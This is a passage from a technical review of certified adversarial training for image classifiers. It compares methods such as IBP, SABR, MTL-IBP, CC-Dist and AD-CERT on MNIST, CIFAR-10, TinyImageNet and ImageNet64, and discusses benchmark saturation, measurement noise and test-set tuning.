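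Two years later, Xu and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 8.73% with another Wide-ResNet, which had 10.26% accuracy under attack. The two networks' ranges between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap, so some of the apparent progress could come from tighter certificates rather than greater robustness. SortNet reached 9.54% certified accuracy in 2022, but its standard accuracy was lower than that of either Wide-ResNet. De Palma and colleagues contrasted that 9.54% with the 57.70% that Singh and colleagues reached in 2023 on ordinary ImageNet against attacks at 4/255. The 57.70% was measured on larger images, at a radius four times as large and without a proof, so the comparison shows how far certified training lagged behind adversarial training in practice, but not how much of the gap came from requiring a proof.

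De Palma and colleagues then made the largest improvement in the table by applying CNN7 and the mixture of attack and IBP losses to ImageNet64. Their tuned SABR network reached 12.39% certified accuracy, and Exp-IBP, the best of their own methods, reached 13.30%. The network also had fewer hidden units, the measure of size that matters most for verification. If its last convolution has stride 2, as in CTBench's version for 64×64 images, it has about 820,000, less than half as many as the Wide-ResNet of 2018.

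For the 2026 results, De Palma widened CNN7's last hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 units so that distillation, which works on that layer's output, would have more features than classes. The 512 extra units roughly double the number of parameters, to about 35 million under the same assumption about stride.

Much of the improvement since 2023 came from better tuning. De Palma reduced the weight of the IBP bounds in CC-IBP from 0.05 to 0.005, which raised both standard and certified accuracy. The retuned CC-IBP gains 3.7 points of standard accuracy and 0.3 points of certified accuracy over Exp-IBP, though part of this may come from the wider layer. Distillation then adds 2.2 points of standard accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy, or about 280 more certified images out of 50,000. Both distillation gains are larger than the variation between runs, as the 95% confidence intervals do not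 overlap for either measure. For certified accuracy, the intervals are 14.12 ± 0.19 with distillation and 13.56 ± 0.15 without it.

Since 2023, standard accuracy on ImageNet64 has risen by almost six points and certified accuracy by less than one. The CC-Dist networks classify 18.35% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Almost a quarter of these images have no proof of robustness, compared with about a seventh for CC-Dist on TinyImageNet and an eleventh on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Better verifiers could raise certified accuracy on ImageNet64 without new training, though a stronger attack might break some of the unproven images.

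### Who leaves ImageNet64 out

Most comparisons of methods use no dataset larger than TinyImageNet. CTBench has no ImageNet64 results, and Melis and colleagues did not test AD-CERT on ImageNet64. De Palma applied distillation to four methods but ran only CC-Dist on ImageNet64, omitting the versions based on SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R because of the computation required. De Palma's survey of published results includes STAPS for the smaller benchmarks but not for ImageNet64.

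Computing time explains most of these gaps. On one graphics card, training a CC-Dist network took De Palma about 90 hours, plus 30 for its teacher, and verification took an estimated 14 days. A CC-IBP network took 86 hours to train and about nine days to verify. At these rates, six runs of each method would take one card about six months. A search over hundreds of settings, like the one Kaulen and colleagues ran on the smaller datasets, is not feasible for most research groups.

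The ImageNet64 table shows the best result at various dates, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of methods because the entries differ in network, verifier, amount of tuning and sometimes the number of test images. Only CC-IBP and CC-Dist have repeated runs under the same conditions, and the two methods differ by a single added term in the loss.

### The first 500 images

Researchers sometimes verify only part of a test set to save time, which can badly distort results on ImageNet64. De Palma compared each CC-Dist network with its teacher on only the first 500 test images. The ImageNet64 student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on those images and 13.96% on all 50,000.

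A random sample of 500 images would typically be off by about 1.6 points, but this result is off by 8.4, so the first 500 images must be harder than average. De Palma does not say why, but the images may be sorted by class. With 50 validation images per class, the first 500 would then cover only ten of the 1,000 classes. The other datasets fit this explanation. TinyImageNet also has 50 test images per class, and its student certified 32.6% of the first 500 images but 27.88% of the whole set. On CIFAR-10, whose test images come in mixed order, the two figures differ by at most 0.3 points at either radius.

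The teacher's certified accuracy of 0.0% on ImageNet64 was measured on the same 500 images, so it may be too low for the dataset as a whole. De Palma also extrapolated the verification times from the first 500 images. Those estimates could be wrong in either direction, because misclassified images need no proof while undecided ones use up the whole time limit. Choosing 500 images at random would remove the bias, but the result would still have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, five times the difference between CC-Dist and CC-IBP.

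## Saturation: when a dataset no longer separates methods

A benchmark (a dataset and a radius) is saturated when well-tuned methods differ on it by no more than measurement noise. Saturation does not depend on how high the scores are. A benchmark can be saturated when every method certifies about 35% of the images, and one where every method certifies over 98% may still separate them.

The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on CNN7 since 2021. The first four rows are figures that Mao and colleagues collected from the original papers. The rest date from 2025 and 2026 and come from new methods or older methods with better settings. For the methods that Kaulen and colleagues retuned, the table gives the highest certified accuracy they list.

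| Method and year | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2021 | 97.95 | 93.10 | 52.85 | 34.97 | 17.87 |
| SABR, 2022 | 98.22 | 93.40 | 62.84 | 35.13 | 20.46 |
| STAPS, 2023 | 98.37 | 93.51 | 62.98 | 34.65 | 22.16 |
| MTL-IBP, 2023 | 98.38 | 93.62 | 63.24 | 35.44 | 26.09 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Mao and colleagues, 2025 | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
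| CC-Dist, 2026 | no figure | no figure | 64.60 | 35.52 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.53 | 93.98 | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | no figure | 93.73 | 64.54 | 35.27 | 30.67 |
| IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | no figure | 94.00 | 55.99 | 35.35 | 21.60 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because the same group tuned both methods with the same code and the same number of training runs. MTL-IBP leads by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 9.1 points on TinyImageNet. Plain IBP leads by 0.3 points on MNIST at 0.3 and by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On those last two benchmarks, a method from 2018 certifies as many images as its successors when tuned equally carefully.

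### What can reach its limit

Scores can converge because the dataset leaves no room for improvement, or because either the family of methods or the network has reached its limit, and each explanation requires a different test.

| Possible limit | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Compare the best certified accuracy with the best accuracy under attack of any network, including networks trained without regard to proofs | The two are close, and no other kind of network certifies more |
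| The family of methods | Try a method of a different kind on the same dataset and radius | It certifies clearly more images |
| The network | Give the same methods a wider or otherwise different network of the same kind | Their scores rise by more than the noise |

The family here consists of methods that train ReLU networks with interval bounds, alone or combined with adversarial attacks. If another kind of network does better, that proves higher scores were possible on the dataset. Failing to find such a network is weaker evidence that they weren't, since nobody knows the highest score a network could reach.

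### How large the noise is

A test set is a sample of possible images. If a network would certify a share p of all such images, its score on n of them has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the six methods in CTBench certify between 93.64% (STAPS) and 93.95% (TAPS) of the 10,000 test images, a gap of 31 images. With p = 0.938 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.24 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, about 0.34 points, so the whole gap is smaller than one standard error.

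This calculation overstates the noise, because Mao and colleagues tested all the networks on the same 10,000 images. An image that two networks both certify, or both fail to certify, adds nothing to the difference between their certified accuracies. All six networks certify 9,180 images and none certifies 452, which leaves 368 on which they disagree. If k of the six networks certify an image, k(6 − k) of the 15 pairs disagree on it. On average, a pair disagrees on about 163 images, compared with roughly 1,160 if the networks failed independently.

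If two networks are equally good, each of these 163 images is as likely to count towards one network's score as the other's. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √163, or about 13 images (0.13 percentage points). This is the error of a paired comparison, and it is less than half the error of an unpaired one.

On this scale, the 31-image gap between TAPS and STAPS is 2.4 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for two methods picked in advance, but these are the best and worst of six. With this much noise, six equally good networks would show a gap of about 23 images between best and worst on average, and a gap of more than 36 about one time in twenty, so a gap of 31 is not surprising.

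Pairing removes noise from the comparison of two trained networks, but a method produces a different network with every random seed. Over three seeds, the standard deviations of the six methods on this benchmark range from 0.05 points for STAPS to 0.21 for MTL-IBP. The average scores of IBP, CROWN-IBP, TAPS and MTL-IBP lie within 0.08 points of each other. SABR and STAPS average about 0.2 points lower, a difference of about 20 images. This gap is several times their own standard deviations, so they may really be slightly worse here. Even with pairing, detecting a difference of 0.1 points at two standard errors would require about 65,000 test images, more than six times as many as MNIST's test set has.

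The same calculations for all five benchmarks, in percentage points, use the six methods in CTBench. No counts of shared failures exist for TinyImageNet.

| Benchmark | Gap between best and worst method | Error of a difference, unpaired | Error of a difference, paired | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03–0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.05–0.21 |
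| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.42 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09–0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.18–0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7.91 | 0.59 | no figure | 0.19–0.42 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP alone causes the wide gap, and the other five methods are within 0.30 points of each other. MNIST at 0.1 is not strictly saturated, because its gap is more than three times the paired error. However, that gap is only 31 images.

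### MNIST has little left to prove

On MNIST at 0.3, a better verifier could certify at most 39 to 78 more images for each of the six networks in CTBench, depending on the network, because attacks succeed on all the other uncertified images. At 0.1, it could certify at most one to seven more. Further progress on MNIST would have to come from more robust networks, since almost all the existing robustness is already proven.

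Adversarially trained networks give an idea of how much more robust a network could be. At radius 0.3, the CNN7 that Mao and colleagues trained against PGD withstands attack on 93.83% of the images, less than the 93.95% certified for a network trained with TAPS. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reaches 95.02%. This suggests that certified accuracy could rise by about one point, although a better attack might lower EDAC's figure.

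The other two tests also show no room for improvement. SortNet certifies 93.40%, and a CNN7 four times as wide as the standard one does no better than well-tuned standard CNN7s.

The networks also fail on largely the same images. IBP training leaves 620 images uncertified with CNN7 and 771 with the smaller CNN5, and 526 images are in both groups. If the two networks failed independently, they would share about 48. Mao and colleagues take such overlaps as a sign that each image has an inherent difficulty that doesn't depend on the method. However, both networks rely on interval bounds, so the shared failures could also reflect a weakness of interval-bound methods. The 452 images that none of the six methods certifies at 0.3 put a loose upper limit of 95.48% on the certified accuracy that combining the methods' strengths could reach.

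Kaulen and colleagues conclude that a performance barrier has likely been reached on MNIST at 0.3. Their search over hundreds of settings found no network that clearly beat earlier results, and they ask researchers to treat reported advances on this benchmark with caution. This seems right. Melis and colleagues call the performance of existing methods on MNIST "already saturated", yet they count AD-CERT's 93.98% certified accuracy as an improvement. That is three more images than TAPS certifies in CTBench and two fewer than the plain IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues, which had only 300 seconds of verification time per image. AD-CERT has higher standard accuracy than that IBP network, though, at 98.85% against 98.52%.

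### CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has room that ReLU networks do not use

Certified accuracy at this radius has risen only 0.87 points in five years, from the 34.97% that Shi and colleagues reached with IBP in 2021 to AD-CERT's 35.84%, now the best figure for a ReLU network. The order of the methods in between is mostly due to chance. In the single runs that CTBench reports, STAPS comes last of the five leading methods with 35.11%, but over three seeds it has the highest average, 35.32%.

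SortNet certifies 40.39% of the same images, so the dataset is not the limit. Better verifiers would not close the gap, because certified accuracy is within 0.8 points of accuracy under attack for every method in CTBench. CNN7 does not seem to be the limit either, since wider and more modern ReLU networks did little or no better. That leaves the family of methods as the limit. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations in this regime, which is plausible but unproven, because SortNet differs from them in more than the type of unit.

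The best settings for each method help explain why the ReLU results are so similar. SABR and MTL-IBP both have plain IBP as a limiting case. In CTBench, the best box for SABR is 10% of the full radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 80% on MNIST at 0.3, the two saturated benchmarks. MTL-IBP's weight on the IBP error rises from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 on both saturated benchmarks, and TAPS confines its attack to one ReLU layer on both, compared with five at 2/255. At large radii, then, the newer methods are close to IBP when well tuned. Mao and colleagues searched only weights between 0.4 and 0.6 for MTL-IBP at these radii, so they could not have found a good setting far from IBP. However, Kaulen and colleagues searched more widely and found the same convergence toward IBP.

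On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy is close to saturated, but standard accuracy still separates the methods. Over six runs of each method, De Palma measured standard accuracies of 55.18% for CC-Dist and 54.13% for CC-IBP, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Their certified accuracies were 35.05% and 34.89%, with intervals of about half a point either way. Much of the older gap in standard accuracy came from weak tuning. IBP's standard accuracy was 48.94% in 2021, and Kaulen and colleagues raised it to 52.59% with slightly higher certified accuracy.

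AD-CERT may be a small exception to this saturation. Over three seeds, it averages 35.78% certified accuracy with a spread of 0.15, while MTL-IBP averages 35.05% in the same code with a spread of 0.90. AD-CERT leads the best three-seed average in CTBench by about half a percentage point.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this stagnation. Kaulen and colleagues want future work to concentrate on large radii because methods have improved least there. De Palma leaves the benchmark out when comparing the gains of successive ReLU methods, arguing that Lipschitz networks are the undisputed state of the art on it. Both positions are reasonable, but a paper that proposes another mixture of attacks and interval bounds has little chance of showing an advantage at 8/255.

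### TinyImageNet still separates methods

On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 17.87% with IBP in 2021 to 30.67% with MTL-IBP in 2026. This 12.8-point gain is about 20 times the error of a difference between two scores. SABR and STAPS together raised the score by 4.3 points, and MTL-IBP added another 3.9. Mao and colleagues then gained 1.6 points by retuning, and Kaulen and colleagues gained another 2.9 the same way.

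How the gain divides between method and tuning depends on which change is counted first. With Kaulen and colleagues' settings, IBP certifies 21.60%, so tuning adds 3.7 points to the old method and switching to MTL-IBP adds another 9.1. If the switch is counted first, it adds 8.2 points with the published settings, and tuning then adds 4.6. Tuning here includes the repairs to batch normalisation and small differences in verification. It accounts for roughly a third of the gain in either order.

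To check whether their code itself could explain the gains, Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations on CIFAR-10 and got scores about the same as the originals or slightly lower. On TinyImageNet, they attribute most of MTL-IBP's improvement to a smaller weight on the IBP error and to larger radii for training and attack.

Incomplete tuning can badly understate a method's accuracy, as it did for SABR. SABR's published certified accuracy was 20.46%, and Mao and colleagues' retuning raised it only to 20.96%. They started from the published box size, 40% of the full radius, and tried only larger ones. De Palma used a box of 0.4%, a hundred times smaller, and SABR averaged 26.46% over four runs. Kaulen and colleagues reached 28.86% certified and 40.61% standard accuracy with SABR, higher than the 28.19% and 40.06% of AD-CERT, which was published four years later. AD-CERT might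 improve as much with an equally thorough search, since Melis and colleagues did little tuning because complete verification takes so much compute.

Certified accuracy on TinyImageNet could saturate too, and the CNN7 architecture may be the first limit. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 withstands AutoAttack on 34.17% of the images, only 3.5 points above the best certified accuracy for a CNN7. Larger networks may have more room, since an adversarially trained PreActResNet18 resisted a 40-step PGD attack on 39.98% of the images, compared with 36.07% for the CNN7. De Palma tried to transfer this advantage by using the larger network as the teacher, but the CNN7 student reached only 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 27.40% when the teacher was another CNN7. The larger teacher had trained for 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100, so a better teacher might still help.

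### Tuning on the test set

Tuning on the test images also inflates most of these scores. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice clearly problematic, but followed it in their main experiments so that others could compare results. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, holding out a random fifth of the training images (10,000) for tuning. At 2/255, every Pareto front tuned on the held-out images was strictly worse than the front tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 this was almost always true. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

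Reporting the best of several settings inflates the score. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is typical for CIFAR-10, the best will on average score 0.46 points above its true level. With a hundred settings, the excess is 0.75 points. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real settings are not all equally good. Choosing among seeds also inflates the score. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers ran three seeds and published the best, which adds about 0.25 points at the same level of noise.

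Some of the drop that Kaulen and colleagues found may be due to a lack of training data, if they trained the networks on only the remaining 40,000 images. The experiment shows that test-set tuning gives higher scores, but it does not cleanly measure how much of the difference is due to selection.

If every method receives the same search on the same test set, all their scores are inflated, which distorts the comparison less than the scores themselves. But researchers usually tune only their own method carefully. CC-Dist certified 64.60% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 in De Palma's experiments but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues trained it in their own setup. On TinyImageNet the two figures were 27.88% and 23.57%. Melis and colleagues name the teacher network as the main remaining difference and acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. For their own method at 8/255, they compared four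 teachers and kept the one whose student certified the most images, 35.84%. The other three students certified between 35.21% and 35.61%.

Large gains remain credible despite these problems. Selection on the test set cannot produce a nine-point lead on TinyImageNet, or the similar lead that MTL-IBP has over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Gains of a few tenths of a point are not credible unless researchers repeat the training with several seeds and tune the rival method just as hard. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw over three seeds.

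De Palma lists how much successive papers improved on the best earlier certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gains were 0.87 points for SABR, 0.14 for STAPS, 0.50 for CC-IBP and 0.92 for CC-Dist, so only SABR and CC-Dist exceed the threshold. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 2.59 points for SABR, 1.70 for STAPS, 0.33 for Exp-IBP and 1.16 for CC-Dist, and all but Exp-IBP exceed it. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs, while the others come from single runs.

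Tuning on held-out training images would need no extra data and hardly any extra computation, but it would lower the scores of the first group to adopt it and make that group's results look worse than its competitors'. This is probably the main reason tuning on the test set persists.

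## Does the order of methods hold from one dataset to the next?

The order of methods holds only partly from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet. A consistent order would let researchers choose a method on CIFAR-10, which takes less compute, and trust that choice on TinyImageNet. At small radii, methods that mix attacks with interval bounds beat plain IBP on every dataset, but the best mixed method varies. At large radii, the methods score so similarly that they can hardly be ranked.

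### Rank correlation across six methods

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two orders are. Rank the methods on each benchmark from 1 (best) downwards, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. With n methods,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two datasets put the methods in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and 0 on average when the orders are unrelated. For six methods, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two datasets.

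Mao and colleagues publish no rank correlations, so the values below were calculated for this report from the certified accuracies in CTBench. The full working for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 against TinyImageNet follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Rank | TinyImageNet | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 1 | 27.73 | 1 | 0 |
| STAPS | 64.21 | 2 | 22.31 | 2 | 0 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 3 | 20.96 | 5 | 4 |
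| TAPS | 61.27 | 4 | 21.58 | 4 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 5 | 22.14 | 3 | 4 |
| IBP | 55.99 | 6 | 19.82 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 8/35 = 0.77. SABR and CROWN-IBP swap places, and the other four methods keep theirs.

The next table compares TinyImageNet with each of the other benchmarks, first using the single runs in CTBench's main table and then the averages over three seeds. Methods with equal scores share a rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

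| Compared with TinyImageNet | ρ, single runs | ρ, three-seed averages |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.03 | 0.37 |

Only CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gives an order like TinyImageNet's, and with just six methods, that match could be luck. Of the 720 possible orders, 37 would match a given order at least this well, so a ρ of 0.77 or more has a 5% chance of arising by luck. With four comparisons, the chance that at least one reaches 0.77 by luck is nearly one in five.

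The value of ρ also depends mainly on the methods ranked first and last. MTL-IBP is first and IBP last on both benchmarks, and ρ would still average 0.71 if the four methods between them were in random order. On TinyImageNet those four are within 1.4 points of each other, so their order is uncertain.

The correlations are fragile. The one at 8/255 rises from −0.03 to 0.37 when five methods that are within 0.3 points of each other in the single runs change order. The MNIST correlations are no more reliable, because the methods there differ by only about 30 images.

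### How retuning changed the order

Kaulen and colleagues tuned four of the six methods again with equal effort. The table gives the highest certified accuracy they list for each.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 64.54 | 30.67 | 35.27 | 93.73 |
| SABR | 64.44 | 28.86 | 34.96 | 93.55 |
| CROWN-IBP | 60.94 | 22.20 | 34.41 | 93.25 |
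| IBP | 55.99 | 21.60 | 35.35 | 94.00 |

The order of methods is now the same on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet: MTL-IBP, SABR, CROWN-IBP, IBP. For these four methods, ρ was 0.8 with CTBench's figures and is now 1. The change comes from SABR, whose certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 20.96% to 28.86%, while CROWN-IBP's rose only from 22.14% to 22.20%. Part of the earlier disagreement between the two datasets was therefore due to poor tuning of SABR.

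STAPS may have the same problem. On TinyImageNet, CTBench set the small box for STAPS to 60% of the full radius, far larger than the best box for SABR on that dataset. But Kaulen and colleagues did not retune STAPS or TAPS.

The perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. Four methods have only 24 possible orders, so two benchmarks would agree completely by luck one time in 24. Kaulen and colleagues chose which network to list from each Pareto front by how well it compared with results in earlier papers, so a front may contain a network with higher certified accuracy than the one listed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over SABR is within the noise. CROWN-IBP also differs slightly between the two datasets, because Kaulen and colleagues dropped loss fusion on CIFAR-10, where the original version worked better.

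The two mixed methods beat the two older ones by at least 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 6.6 on TinyImageNet. There may be no real order among the mixed methods. In De Palma's code, the average certified accuracies of SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP differ by at most 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.09 on TinyImageNet.

### Dataset size or radius?

Two things could explain the remaining disagreement. Methods might behave differently on larger datasets, which have more images, more classes and larger images. Or the order might depend on how large ε is relative to what the dataset allows, so that a method that does well at small radii has no advantage at large ones.

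With the retuned networks, the four benchmarks pair up by radius and not by dataset. The order of methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a ρ of 1 with TinyImageNet, while the order at 8/255 has a ρ of −0.2 with TinyImageNet and matches MNIST at 0.3 exactly. Dataset size probably isn't the main factor, since the two CIFAR-10 benchmarks use the same images and should otherwise resemble TinyImageNet about equally. The match between the two large radii is weak evidence, however, because the best three methods are within half a point of each other on both.

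A better test is how much the newer methods improve on IBP. Raw gains in accuracy are hard to compare across datasets, since IBP leaves 1.74% of images uncertified on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 80.18% on TinyImageNet. The table therefore shows the percentage by which the best method in CTBench reduces the number of images IBP leaves uncertified. It also gives the weight on the IBP error that worked best for MTL-IBP, as a rough guide to the relative size of ε.

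| Benchmark | Best IBP weight | Uncertified, IBP (%) | Uncertified, best method (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.74 | 1.48 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 44.01 | 35.59 | 19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05 | 80.18 | 72.27 | 10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.20 | 6.05 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 64.72 | 64.59 | 0.2% |

The newer methods eliminate 10–19% of the failures at the three small radii and 2% or less at the two large ones. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 each appear in both groups. Mao and colleagues found a likely reason. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, networks with looser interval bounds always had higher certified accuracy. At the larger radius this no longer held, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. They infer that large perturbations require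 strong regularisation, which plain IBP already supplies.

The radius explains how much the mixed methods gain, but not which of them does best. TAPS ranks first on MNIST at 0.1 and fourth on TinyImageNet, and MTL-IBP does the reverse. Dataset size or the number of classes could cause this, but so could noise, since the four mixed methods are within 0.15 points of each other on MNIST at 0.1.

The usual benchmarks cannot separate these causes because they include TinyImageNet only at a radius of 1/255. They also don't show whether the older methods would catch up on a large dataset at a large radius. Training the same methods on TinyImageNet at 4/255 would test that directly, but certified accuracy might fall so low that the methods would again be hard to tell apart.

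### When Pareto fronts cross

Ranking by certified accuracy alone ignores standard accuracy. If the Pareto fronts of two methods cross, neither is better overall.

Kaulen and colleagues found that, at small radii, the leading method can depend on whether standard or certified accuracy matters more. On TinyImageNet, SABR leads at high standard accuracy, with one network reaching 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP leads at high certified accuracy, with one network reaching 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy is tiny.

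The order of methods still changes between datasets when standard and certified accuracy are added into one score. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original MTL-IBP paper tuned for this sum. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best listed SABR network scores higher than the best MTL-IBP network, 146.07 to 144.41. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP scores higher, 70.42 to 69.52.

The crossing on TinyImageNet may be partly due to the limited search. SABR's front there contains seven networks, while MTL-IBP's contains only two, which are almost identical. MTL-IBP can reach higher standard accuracy than either of those two. In De Palma's experiments it averaged 41.20% standard and 26.37% certified accuracy, nearly the same as SABR's 41.13% and 26.46%. A longer search might therefore extend MTL-IBP's front into the region where SABR now leads.

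Kaulen and colleagues report a different order at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at high standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best at high certified accuracy. The individual networks they list do not illustrate this. For example, a CROWN-IBP network with 55.11% standard and 33.77% certified accuracy is worse on both measures than an MTL-IBP network with 55.29% and 34.49%. They describe the differences at this radius as modest.

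### Where distillation helps

The gain from adding one component is easier to follow across datasets than a full ranking. De Palma trained four methods with and without distillation in the same code. The table gives the change in average accuracy from distillation, in percentage points, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The CC-IBP figures are averages over six runs, and the others are averages over four.

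| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet64 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | +1.76 / +0.92 | +2.55 / +1.16 | +2.21 / +0.56 | +1.05 / +0.16 |
| MTL-IBP | +1.82 / +0.88 | +2.65 / +0.89 | not tested | +0.64 / −0.11 |
| SABR | +1.84 / +0.79 | +2.79 / +0.85 | not tested | +0.80 / −0.05 |
| IBP-R | +1.41 / +0.90 | +3.09 / +1.07 | not tested | not tested |

Distillation raised certified accuracy in all nine comparisons at small radii. For SABR and IBP-R, the confidence intervals with and without distillation overlap, so those gains are inconclusive on their own, but nine gains in nine comparisons are unlikely to be luck. At 8/255, distillation did not raise certified accuracy for any of the three methods tested, though it still raised standard accuracy slightly. The gain in certified accuracy therefore carries over from 32×32 images with ten classes to 64×64 images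 with 1,000 classes, but not from small radii to 8/255 on the same images.

De Palma suggests that distillation helps less at 8/255 because student and teacher are less alike there. ImageNet64 does not fit this explanation well. Its student reaches 70% of the teacher's standard accuracy, about the same share as at 8/255 (71%), yet distillation still improves its certified accuracy. The weight on the interval bounds, 0.005 on ImageNet64 and 0.5 at 8/255, separates the two cases better. Such a strong constraint at 8/255 probably leaves the student little room to match its teacher.

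### The dispute over CC-Dist

When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy at small radii was far below De Palma's figures. Each cell gives standard accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy, in per cent. De Palma's figures are averages over six runs.

| Benchmark | CC-Dist, De Palma | CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues |
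|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 | 81.04 / 69.97 / 59.80 | 79.21 / 68.38 / 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 | 54.32 / 35.69 / 34.55 | 53.49 / 36.46 / 35.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 | 43.79 / 32.66 / 23.57 | 41.38 / 30.68 / 27.68 |

The ranking of AD-CERT and CC-Dist depends on which CC-Dist figures are used. Against Melis and colleagues' own CC-Dist figures, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.40 points higher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.11 points higher on TinyImageNet. Against De Palma's averages, AD-CERT leads by less than a point on every benchmark, while CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy on all three. The methods would then occupy different points on the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy.

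At 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81% with the four teachers that Melis and colleagues tried. The highest of these is within De Palma's confidence interval of plus or minus half a point, so there is little difference to explain.

At the two small radii, the networks from both groups have almost the same standard accuracy and accuracy under attack, and differ only in how many images were certified. Either Melis and colleagues' networks are harder to verify, or their verifier was less likely to finish. They used a different program from De Palma's and gave branch and bound 400 seconds per image, while De Palma's setup allowed up to 600. Their program certified AD-CERT well, but the shorter limit could hurt CC-Dist more if its networks need more branch and bound.

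Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with the same weight on the interval bounds and the same ℓ1 penalty as De Palma, but with a different teacher and the other settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, they attacked within twice the radius, while De Palma attacked within the radius itself. They also gave 30% of the training weight to unaltered images, which De Palma's loss leaves out after the first epoch. Using the same settings for both methods makes the comparison controlled, but it favours whichever method the settings suit.

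De Palma's figures are probably the better estimate of what CC-Dist can do. CC-IBP without distillation averages 63.51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 26.45% on TinyImageNet in De Palma's code. If the lower CC-Dist results were right, distillation would make CC-IBP much worse, but it improved CC-IBP in De Palma's repeated runs.

The groups also disagree about what the student should imitate. On CIFAR-10, De Palma found that matching the teacher's features worked better than matching its class scores at both radii. Melis and colleagues found the reverse, but the results do not directly contradict each other, because De Palma applied the matching to a mixture of attacked scores and interval bounds, while AD-CERT leaves the interval bounds out of the matching.

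De Palma has released code and sample trained networks. Running Melis and colleagues' verifier on one of those networks would show whether the missing proofs are due to training or verification.

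## The argument that small benchmarks say little about larger scale

At small radii, the methods that do best on CIFAR-10 also do best on TinyImageNet, but both results come from the same seven-layer network. A sceptic could doubt that either result carries over to larger networks and harder data. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers compare certified training methods almost entirely on one small network, CNN7.
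2. The easier datasets no longer separate the methods.
3. The order of methods at small scale, and the size of their gains, do not predict what happens at larger scale.
4. So the published results are uninformative about larger scale.

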